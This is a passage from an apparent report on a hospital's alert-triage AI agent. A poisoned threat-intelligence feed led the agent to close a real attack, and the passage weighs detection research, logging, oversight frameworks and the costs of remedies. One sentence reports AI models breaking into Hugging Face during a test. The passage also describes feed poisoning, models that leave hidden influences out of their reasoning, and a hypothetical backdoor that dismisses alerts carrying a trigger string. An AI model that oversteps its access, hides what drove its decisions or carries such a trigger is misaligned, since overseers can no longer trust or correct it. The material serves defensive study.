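The agents rejected some false claims, including some the researchers had given them directly. According to Park and colleagues, whether an agent rejected a false claim depended on what it could use to contradict the claim, and they sort claims into three levels. The hospital examples in the last column are illustrations and were not part of the study.

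| Level of claim | What could refute it | What the agents did | Similar claim at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable against local evidence | Code or settings the agent can read | Almost always rejected it | "This server runs the update program" |
| Dependent on the model's knowledge | Facts the model learned in training | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones adopted | "This famous address belongs to Microsoft" |
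| Beyond the agent's view | Evidence the agent doesn't have | Almost always adopted it | "This new address is a harmless update server" |

The real vulnerabilities followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-known ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that defenders have written about at length. It accepted false claims about seven of eight vulnerabilities published after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in the Redis database, where Opus 4.6 had enough information about the software to identify the mistake. An older model accepted the same claim.

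The levels fit the outcomes partly because the researchers considered which claims the model adopted when assigning levels to the real vulnerabilities. The levels therefore describe these results better than they would predict new ones. Still, none of the agents tried to get the missing evidence, for example by checking which version of a program was installed.

On five puzzles where the agent had always adopted the false claim, the researchers told it to separate what it could verify from what it couldn't, and adoption fell to zero or close to it. In these puzzles, though, the agent could use the program's source code instead. An instruction like this can make an agent doubt a claim, but it can't supply the right answer when the evidence is missing. Retrieving several articles also reduced adoption substantially when an accurate one existed, but not when none did.

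At 03:10 the hospital's agent was the least able to detect the poisoning, because it had one listing and nothing to check it against. But the hospital could have given it a list of the software on each server and the addresses from which the makers distribute updates. The agent could then have found that no program on this server used the listed address. Even without such a list, it could have counted how many of the hospital's machines contacted the address, since more than one machine usually contacts a real update server.

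None of these checks would have proved that the entry was false, but they didn't need to. It is hard to recognise a planted entry, but much easier to notice that a verdict depends on a single claim the agent hasn't confirmed. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent in that position seek more evidence or defer to a person.

### Scoring the source

New threat intelligence often can't be checked against anything, because nobody else has seen the threat yet. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, therefore score where a document stands among other documents. They adapt PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. The calculation has four steps:

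1. A language model compares pairs of related documents and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the later one builds on the earlier one. Each rating becomes a weighted link.
2. Every document starts with the same small base score and gains a share of the score of each later document that builds on it. Support from a well-supported document counts for more.
3. Once a document passes a set age, it loses 1% of that score for each further month.
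4. The method adds the average score of the authors' earlier documents, then rescales all the totals to run from 0 to 1.

When someone asks a question, the system finds twice as many passages as it needs, keeps the half with the highest scores, and gives those scores to the language model that writes the answer.

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on a standard set of questions, with one to five planted documents for each. It improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. Steps 3 and 4 were not used because the data did not include authors or dates.

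They then asked the system five questions about known hacking groups, using about 300 excerpts from security reports and news, and planted ten false passages for each question. The system answered four correctly. On the fifth, the search returned only planted passages, all with low scores, and the system declined to answer. The researchers acknowledge that five questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

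Their last example closely resembles the hospital case. Before an attack, a fictional attacker publishes a blog post that describes his web domain as a harmless source of software updates and advises readers to suppress alerts about it. Without AuthRank, the system classified the domain as benign based on that post alone. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05 out of 1, and the system reported the domain's status as unknown.

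"Unknown" is the right answer here, but it helps only if the agent then escalates the alert. CORTEX, the triage system described earlier, grouped alerts that had too little evidence with those that needed no action.

AuthRank also gives low scores to true first reports of new threats, just as it does to false ones, because no later document can have built on them yet. Jia and colleagues didn't measure how often their method ranks accurate new reports too low. This matters less for "harmless" listings, where doubting a true one only leads to an extra investigation.

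The hijacked account is a more serious problem. If the contributor had a good record, step 4 would have raised the score of the attacker's entry. Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who neither knows about the scoring nor tries to exploit it, and they list impersonating an author among the attacks they have yet to study.

### When several feeds agree

The hospital could have required a second feed to confirm the listing, but feeds share few entries. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of hostile addresses over nearly eight months in 2017 and 2018. In each of four categories (malware, spam, hijacked machines and attempts to exploit software flaws), over 97% of entries appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password-guessing attacks and 73% for scanning.

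Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial services, which typically cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Even for 22 attacker groups that both services claimed to track, the overlap averaged only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. Shared indicators appeared in one service about a month before the other. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) still relies on these figures, so newer measurements of paid feeds seem to be scarce.

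More recent data on free sources also shows little overlap. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) matched three public blocklists against a week of real internet traffic in June 2025. Only 30 of the domain names that users looked up were on more than one list. *TIBlender* (2026), a system that gathers warning signs from social media, compared its findings with six public feeds. Each feed was missing between 83.0% and 99.6% of those findings.

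These studies all covered "hostile" listings. "Harmless" listings may overlap more, because many lists include the same famous websites, but a second feed will usually have no entry for an obscure address. A strict two-source rule would therefore send many harmless alerts to analysts unless it used a better second source, such as the software maker's own list of update addresses.

An address with no entry is also easy to mistake for a harmless one. *BotScan* (2026) found 183 live servers that criminals were using to control networks of hijacked devices and looked them up in well-known services. It counted 153 of them as benign on IBM's X-Force, but that included any address X-Force had not clearly marked as malicious, so the 153 may include servers the service had no information about. On VirusTotal, where *BotScan* counted missing reports separately, only 2 of the 183 were rated benign and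 37 had no report. A customer whose agent treats "no report" as "harmless" can miss an attack even without poisoning.

When two feeds do agree, one may have copied the other, as antivirus companies did with false detections on VirusTotal. Li and colleagues found that 93% of one small feed's entries also appeared in a much larger feed, which had listed 88% of the shared entries first. The small feed may have copied the large one, or the large one may have detected the attacks sooner. The study's timing comparisons could not rule out copying.

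The earlier calculation shows how much copying matters. It involved 10,000 alerts, including 500 attacks, and a poisoned feed that listed the addresses behind 54.5 of those attacks as harmless. Suppose the agent closes an alert only if a second feed agrees. Without copying, the second feed would list 90% of harmless addresses and 1% of hostile ones as harmless, but it copies some of the first feed's entries.

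| Share of the first feed's "harmless" entries that the second copies | Attacks closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 7,695 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 7,781 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 8,123 |
| All | 54.5 | 8,550 |

An independent second feed catches 99% of the attacks that would otherwise be missed. A second feed that copies a tenth of the first feed's entries leaves about 11 times as many missed attacks as an independent one. Both figures assume that the attacker hasn't poisoned the second feed separately.

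Some ways of rating feeds count copied entries as confirmation. *FeedRank* (Meier, Gugelmann and colleagues, 2018) gives a feed credit when its entries later appear in other feeds. In tests with 27 real feeds, this stopped dishonest suppliers from improving their rank by adding random entries or copying from the best feeds. But if several feeds copied one planted entry, the feed that published it first would gain credit. The researchers also acknowledge that many colluding feeds could manipulate the ranking.

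The remedy is to record each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed. An agent could then count original observers instead of feeds, so two feeds repeating one contributor would count once. Li and colleagues warn that services that combine reports from many contributors can lose this information. A community that removes contributors' names to protect them can still give each contributor a permanent code, so that subscribers can tell when entries share a source without learning who it is.

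### What a record of the decision must hold

Whatever logs the law requires, an investigator who wants to know why the agent closed the 03:10 alert needs at least the following.

| What to keep | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A copy of the feed entry as it stood | What the agent read, even if the supplier later changes or deletes the entry |
| The entry's original source, and when the supplier posted it and the agent read it | Whether other evidence came from the same source, and whether the entry dates from after the hijacking |
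| Every search and its result | What the agent looked for, what it found and what it never tried |
| The version of the model and its instructions | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| The rule and the permission that applied | Why a verdict became a closure without anyone's approval |

The hospital's log needs more than a link to the feed entry, because the community will probably delete the entry when it discovers the hijacking.

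Records should also distinguish a search that failed from one that ran properly and matched nothing. Tsegai and colleagues' test system kept the error message for a failed search and recorded a search with no matches as empty. Without that distinction, an investigator couldn't tell whether the hospital's logs contained nothing unusual or the agent had mistyped its query. The test system's records were complete enough for the researchers to reconstruct the outcome of all 6,235 investigations.

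Keeping this much detail takes little storage. The agent that used the most tokens (fragments of words) in those tests processed about 33,000 per alert, or roughly 130 kilobytes of text. At 2,000 closures a day, that is less than 100 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The hospital, the vendor and the community each hold part of this record. The vendor knows the model version, the community knows which account posted the entry, and the hospital knows what permission the security chief had given. If the vendor discards its part after 30 days, the hospital may never be able to reconstruct a break-in it discovers in the third month.

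### Withdrawing an entry and reopening alerts

Records can also help while there is still time to stop the attack. If each closure lists the feed entries it relied on, the vendor can build an index linking each entry to every closure that used it. When the community withdraws an entry, the vendor's software can re-evaluate those closures without it and reopen any that no longer meet the standard.

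Suppose again that the community discovers the hijacking on the third day. By then the hospital's agent has closed about 6,000 alerts. Analysts in Microsoft's trial took 1.8 minutes over each harmless email. At that rate, checking all the alerts would take 180 hours, and checking only the 300 or so that relied on one outside source would take nine. With an index, the analyst might have only a handful to check and could finish in a morning.

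This works only if the community reports the problem in a usable form. Li and colleagues distinguish feeds that publish a complete current list from feeds that announce only new entries. When an entry disappears from a complete list, subscribers can't tell whether it was false or merely out of date. In a feed of new entries, the old one may never appear again. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which 46% of respondents were dissatisfied that suppliers didn't remove expired entries. The STIX format lets a supplier mark an entry as revoked, but this helps only if the supplier uses the mark and the subscriber's software acts on it.

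The notice should also cover everything the hijacked account posted after the attacker took it over, since he may have planted more than one address. Withdrawals need the same protection as new entries, because an attacker could otherwise withdraw thousands of accurate entries and overwhelm analysts with reopened alerts.

A closure can also depend on an earlier closure. If the server contacts the same address again on the fourth day, the agent may close the new alert because it closed the first one as harmless. The feed doesn't appear in the record of the second closure, so a search for the withdrawn entry would miss it. An index has to record earlier verdicts as evidence so that a search can follow the chain from one closure to the next.

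### Why the agent's own explanation may mislead

The hospital's agent wrote that it closed the alert because a trusted feed listed the address as harmless. That may not be the real reason. The simpler agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested usually dismissed attacks when their log searches came back empty, with no feed involved. The hospital's agent might have closed the alert for the same reason, then cited the listing because it made a better explanation.

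Language models do leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, and answering quiz questions differs from handling alerts, but the result is a good reason not to treat an agent's explanation as proof of why it suppressed an alert.

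Running the agent again may not reproduce what it did the first time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times, using the setting that is supposed to remove random choice, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the calculation changed slightly with the number of other requests the server was handling. They differed mostly in wording, but an agent that words a search differently may get different records back.

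An agent can also change its verdict without new evidence. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, an agent called Self-Refine reversed its own verdict in 95 cases, and in 74 of them it had found no new record. If the hospital reran its agent once and the agent escalated the alert, that would show only that the agent could have decided differently.

A fairer test would replay the alert many times from the saved evidence with the same model version, half the time with the feed entry and half without it. Suppose the agent closes the alert in 95 of 100 runs with the entry and in 20 of 100 without it. Then the entry made a large difference, and the community's security deserves close attention. If the agent still closes the alert in 90 of 100 runs without the entry, the poisoning hardly mattered, and the main fault lies in how the vendor's agent handles an empty search. Either result would show how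 the agent tends to behave, but couldn't establish why it closed the alert that night.

The same test can expose a different kind of poisoning. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a hypothetical security team that switches to a modified version of its model because it scores better on a benchmark. Somebody has trained that version to dismiss any alert containing a certain string of text. In that case, removing the feed entry would not change the result, but going back to the previous model would change it. The hospital can make that comparison only if it knows which version was running and the vendor still has a copy of the old one.

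### Who could have detected what at the hospital

The community had the best chance of recognising that the entry was false. Besides the checks on contributors described earlier, it could have sent each contributor a copy of everything posted under that contributor's name. The real account holder would have known at once that it hadn't vouched for this server. An attacker could still have hidden the message, but he would have had to break into the contributor's email as well.

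The vendor had little chance of recognising a false entry in someone else's feed. But it could have had the agent check whether its verdict depended on an unconfirmed listing, using an instruction like the one Park and colleagues tested. It may also have been able to compare customers. If only one of 400 organisations using the agent has a server contacting this supposed update service, the listing looks doubtful.

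The night analyst had no chance of detecting anything, but the hospital group knew what software its server ran, or could have asked the person who maintained it. That information was enough to make the closure look wrong, even without any knowledge of the hijacking. The group could have used it only if the agent could read a software list or a reviewer picked out the closure during the nine days, and the security chief had arranged for neither.

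The hospital group and the vendor can therefore fairly say that they couldn't have known about the hijacked account. That explains why they didn't report the false entry, but not why the agent relied on it to close an alert.

Missing the false entry would have been easier to excuse if the attacker had been more skilful. Li and colleagues note that large content-delivery networks serve hundreds of thousands of websites from shared addresses, and that criminals use these networks too. If the attacker had worked through a shared address that the hospital's software used for updates, the software list would have supported the false entry. The agent, the maintainer and a careful reviewer might all have agreed that the connection was harmless.

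## What human oversight policies require when an agent suppresses an alert

A skilled attacker could fool the agent, the server's maintainer and even a careful reviewer, so the hospital needs to decide in advance which alerts the agent may close on its own. Governments have begun publishing advice on supervising AI agents. None of the four most relevant texts mentions suppressing a security alert, so the hospital would have to work out how their general rules apply.

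Singapore's digital ministry launched a framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current edition, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and was updated in June. IMDA, the government agency responsible for the framework, revised the text after more than 60 companies commented.

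Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The third text, the EU's AI Act of 2024, is the only one with the force of law. The fourth is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, before companies were using agents widely.

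| | Singapore's framework | Six-agency guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | No |
| Who must answer? | The deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent | Whoever the organisation names | The vendor for the design, the deploying organisation for the use | The organisation's leaders |
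| Does it reach suppression? | Only if the organisation rates suppression as high-stakes | Only if the organisation judges that an error would be costly | Almost certainly not | Not specifically |
| What about corrupted outside data? | Trace how untrusted data moves through the system | Consider how far to trust each source and check critical points against several | Protect against poisoned training data and deceptive inputs | Plan for failures in outside data |
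| What records? | Actions and decisions, in logs that nobody can delete | Tools used and information retrieved | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Documented risks and roles, with no set log |

A regulator deciding whether the hospital's measures were "appropriate" under NIS2 could still treat the voluntary texts as evidence of good practice. But the six agencies offer only general advice and disclaim any liability for losses from relying on it.

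### Who must answer

IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. Leaders decide what an agent may be used for and what data it may access, and security teams set its basic safeguards. If a vendor discloses too little about its agent, the organisation should consider limiting the agent's tasks. On that advice, a hospital that couldn't find out what its agent counted as "high confidence" should have considered limiting what the agent was allowed to do.

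The six agencies treat accountability as a category of risk in its own right, with three parts:

- **Actions and processes:** an agent's reasoning is hard to follow, it may pass work to other agents, and the same request can lead to different actions.
- **Accuracy:** a language model may fill gaps in the evidence from its own memory without making that clear.
- **Visibility:** an agent can work faster than people can watch, and its tools may operate outside the organisation's monitoring.

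In their example, a group of agents makes a wrong payment, and no one can tell from the fragmented logs which agent was at fault. The hospital has a different problem, because only the sharing community's records can show who posted the false entry.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but don't specify who the owner should be. A hospital could technically comply by naming the night analyst as the owner, even though the analyst chose neither the agent's permissions nor its threat intelligence feeds.

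Article 26 of the AI Act is stricter on this point, requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An analyst with 43 seconds for each closure has little authority or support.

### Corrupted data and the records it leaves

Policies on "data poisoning" mostly concern the data used to train a model, whereas the hospital's attacker corrupted a threat intelligence feed. The joint guidance defines the term in terms of training data, and the preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives training data as its example.

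The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to consider how trustworthy each data source is, and organisations to confirm critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. They also suggest having several agents check one another's work, which wouldn't help if all of them relied on the same poisoned feed.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers inputs designed to make a high-risk system err, which could include a planted listing in a threat feed. Article 26 requires a deploying organisation that controls the input data to ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. That is a poor test for this kind of attack, because a feed that is more than 99% accurate could pass it and still contain the planted listing that leads the agent to suppress an alert.

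IMDA recommends a more useful exercise called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. Applied to the hospital, it would take four steps:

1. Mark every entry from the community feed as untrusted.
2. Follow an entry into the agent's evidence.
3. Follow the agent's verdict to the rule that closes the alert.
4. Look for any point at which an independent check could stop a false entry.

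The hospital had no such point. Its security team could have discovered that on paper before the attacker did anything.

Under the joint guidance, organisations should log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and should prevent agents from writing to the logs. This covers more of what an investigator would need than the AI Act's general rule, which requires high-risk systems to automatically record events relevant to their risks. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show which reference database the system searched and which input produced a match. A similar rule for security agents would preserve a record of which feed entry led the agent to close an alert.

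### Whether the AI Act covers security agents

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. If Article 14 applied to the hospital's agent, the security chief's blanket permission would be hard to defend, because people cannot override alert closures they do not see.

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement almost certainly doesn't apply to a hospital's security agent. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the relevant high-risk category covers "safety components" used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals aren't on that list. Another part of the Act covers AI that triages emergency patients, but not AI that triages security alerts.

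Electricity companies are on the list, so whether an electricity company's security agent is high-risk depends on Recital 55, a passage in the Act's preamble. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. For example, the European Commission does not class a system that watches an energy grid's communication networks for intruders as high-risk, but a system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports the same exclusion for cybersecurity tools in the Commission's draft guidelines.

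Recital 55 probably settles the matter, because it depends on what a tool is for and not on how well it works, but there is some room to argue otherwise. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. The amended definition of a safety component, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a missed attack on a power grid could do that. The Commission's example also describes a system that alerts security staff and runs separately from the equipment controlling the grid, whereas an agent that closes alerts does the opposite of alerting staff.

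The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, similarly explains in its preamble that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A vendor that advertises its agent as protecting patients' lives would invite more scrutiny than one that advertises faster triage.

The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk AI. According to National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Even if an agent did count as high-risk, the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 would not apply to it for at least another year.

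Like any organisation that uses AI, the hospital must take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, whatever the class of its agent. This duty is weaker than the original one, which was to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Teaching analysts how a false listing can mislead the agent would be a sensible way to comply. The hospital's binding duties to supervise the agent properly come from NIS2 and the GDPR.

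### NIST's work on agents

NIST's 2023 framework recommends that an organisation's leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and that the organisation define how people will oversee each system. It also recommends contingency plans for failures in high-risk outside data or AI systems. A hospital that followed this advice would have planned how to recheck its closed alerts after a feed turned out to be false. But the framework lets the organisation decide whether a feed is important enough to need such a plan.

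NIST's projects on agents are more recent. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. That December it released a preliminary draft that was partly about using AI for cyber defence. In early 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents and launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how agents prove their identity and get permission to act.

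These projects had not produced settled rules by May, when the six agencies published their guidance. The agencies referred readers to NIST's general documents on AI risk, network security and secure software, none of which was written for agents. The identity project could help an investigator establish which agent closed an alert and with whose permission, but it wouldn't help the agent find out whether an address was really harmless.

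### Why suppression slips past the checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as editing sensitive data, permanently deleting files or making payments. The joint guidance gives resetting systems and deleting critical records as examples. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". It also said organisations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what agents do.

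The closure at 03:10 looks harmless by these standards because an analyst could easily have reopened the alert, but reopening it after nine days would not have undone the encryption. For this purpose, a suppression is reversible only if someone is likely to discover the mistake before the attacker does serious harm. That depends on how soon people check closed alerts and how fast attackers work.

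One of IMDA's case studies has this weakness. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. It placed 60% of requests in a low-risk tier, including password resets and access requests. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a cross-section every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

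Errors in the low-risk tier can cause lasting damage even though every action is reversible, contrary to the case study's reasoning. If a company resets a password for an impostor, for example, changing it back does not undo what the impostor did while logged in. The agent asks the person who made a request to confirm its solution, so an honest user can object, but a security alert has no requester who could object.

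The audit schedule would probably not have protected the hospital either. If a reviewer checked closed alerts every 14 days, the chance of a check during the attacker's nine days would be 9/14, or 64%. If the reviewer then looked at a random 2% of closures, the overall chance of seeing the 03:10 alert in time would be about 1.3%.

Of the voluntary texts, the joint guidance comes closest to addressing this gap. It recommends approval wherever "the cost of error is high", which would cover an alert on a server full of patient records. It also advises that people, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The hospital's security chief wrote the general rule, but the agent decided which alerts a person saw, based on its own confidence.

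Readers can easily miss that wording because every example alongside it involves an agent taking drastic action. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions oversight of "high-impact or irreversible actions" but leaves out the cost of error. The agencies also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and CISA (2026) stresses that agents shouldn't get broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would stop the hospital's agent from closing alerts on critical servers. But a security chief who considers closing false alarms routine could believe the hospital was already following it.

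The agencies also recommend that agents stop and call a person when they are uncertain. This protects against weak evidence, but not against poisoned intelligence that makes the agent confident.

Singapore's framework does not explicitly require human oversight when an agent suppresses an alert, though a careful reader could infer the requirement from its risk factors. These include how much error an activity can tolerate and how critical the supported processes are, and both would count against closing alerts automatically on important servers. Its discussion of reversibility considers later obligations, such as a contract the agent has signed, but not the lost chance to stop an attack.

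The AI Act largely avoids this gap because Article 14 applies to a high-risk system as a whole, regardless of how drastic each action is, but it doesn't cover the hospital's agent. Australia's rules for its own government agencies also go beyond individual checkpoints. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) describes continuous supervision by staff who can pause or stop an agent, though someone watching 2,000 closures a day would still have trouble knowing which one to stop.

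A short addition to any of these texts would fix the problem: organisations should treat a decision not to escalate as an action and rate it by the harm that would follow if it were wrong.

### What the remedies would cost

The hospital could use that rule to identify dangerous suppressions, but not to decide what to do about them. The costs below are for comparison and build on the earlier invented example, in which 100 of the agent's 2,000 daily closures rely on one outside source and an investigation costs $50. The added assumptions are that ten of those 100 closures involve critical machines and that an analyst's time costs $100 an hour.

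**Approval for closures that rest on one outside source.** If analysts review all 100 of these closures each day without seeing the agent's verdict, the reviews cost $400 a day and the harmless alerts they reopen cost another $1,700, at the rates worked out earlier from Microsoft's trial. The total is about $770,000 a year. Requiring approval only for the ten closures on critical machines reduces it to about $77,000, but an attacker could start on a less important machine and move from there to a critical one.

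The agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert on a critical machine, and may do so only if the hospital's own records support the outside listing. If a list of approved software and update addresses settles eight of the ten cases automatically, analysts investigate the other two for $100 a day, or about $37,000 a year, plus the cost of maintaining the list. This is cheaper than approval and doesn't depend on a tired analyst's suspicion. It also fits IMDA's advice to build limits into the system instead of relying on written instructions to the agent.

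**Expiry dates.** A suppression lapses after a set time, and the agent must then examine the alert again with fresh evidence. Rechecking each day's 100 single-source closures after one, three and seven days would cost about $12,000 a year at 11 cents a check. If the community had withdrawn the false entry on the third day, the check on the seventh day would have reopened the alert with two days to spare. If the entry was still in the feed, the agent might repeat its mistake.

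Two companies in IMDA's framework already use expiry in other settings. Tencent's coding agent needs new permission to edit files in each session. Cyber Sierra's agent gave wrong answers when it relied on an old questionnaire whose supporting documents had expired, so the company attached expiry dates and other details to the agent's sources. A security agent that cites its own earlier closure of an alert as evidence makes a similar mistake.

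**Audits of the reviewers.** IMDA's latest edition suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they decide. A low overrule rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thought, or that the agent is usually right. If two of the 100 closures are wrong, a perfect reviewer has the same overrule rate as a careless one who overrules two at random.

An organisation can use staged attacks to distinguish a reviewer who catches 83% of attacks from one who catches half. With 20 staged attacks a month, the first would find about 17 and the second about ten. If each test takes an hour to prepare, the tests cost about $25,000 a year.

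**A named owner for each feed** would decide what the agent may use the feed for, check how the supplier protects its accounts, and act on correction notices. At two hours a month for each of ten feeds, the work would cost $24,000 a year. None of the four texts requires one. The closest arrangement is in IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore, where a technology-risk team advises on the data sources connected to a report-writing agent.

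| Remedy | Rough yearly cost | Effect at the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, all machines | $770,000 | An analyst sees the 03:10 closure | The analyst may trust the same feed |
| Approval, critical machines only | $77,000 | The same, if the server counts as critical | The attacker can start elsewhere |
| Higher evidence bar on critical machines | $37,000 | The agent can't close the alert on the listing alone | The attacker may use a genuine update address |
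| Expiry after one, three and seven days | $12,000 | The alert reopens once the entry is gone | The entry may still be there |
| Audits with staged attacks | $25,000 | None directly, but they show whether approval works | They catch no real attacks |
| Feed owners | $24,000 | Somebody acts on the community's warning | The community must discover the hijacking first |

The higher evidence bar, expiry dates and feed owners would together cost about $73,000 a year, slightly less than approval on critical machines alone. They pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a $10 million loss by about 0.7 percentage points. Approval for all 100 closures would have to lower it by 7.7 points, which is a lot to expect from reviewers who may be reading the same false entry. The hospital would do better to start with the three cheaper measures and add approval where it lacks its own records to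 check against.

### Attackers who don't wait for approval

Some defenders will object that any step involving a person is too slow. An analyst with a long queue can't match the speed of current attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that attackers are using AI to develop attacks faster and carry them out at scale. CrowdStrike found that in 2024, criminals who broke into a network took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and the fastest took 51 seconds.

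This is a strong argument against requiring approval before an agent contains an attack, but a weak one against requiring approval before it closes an alert. The alert stays open while the closure awaits approval, so the wait gives the attacker no more time than closing the alert immediately would.

The agent can also act while it waits. At 03:10 it could have blocked the unknown address for a few hours and sent the alert to the night analyst. If the address had belonged to an update server, the block would have delayed an update, and somebody would probably have noticed. If the analyst had taken six hours to reach the alert, the attacker would have been cut off from that address for those six hours, whereas he actually kept his connection to it for nine days.

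An attacker might trick the agent into automatically blocking an address the hospital needs, much as forged traffic led to complaints against innocent Tor relays. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping blocks brief and exempting addresses that its own records show it needs. Disconnecting a patient-records server is much more serious because it could delay treatment, so a person should normally approve it.

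Analysts may also fall behind, especially if an attacker floods them with false alarms. The hospital might then be tempted to let the agent clear the backlog. IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when nobody is available to approve it. For a suppression, that means leaving the alert open and keeping any temporary block in place until an analyst reviews it.
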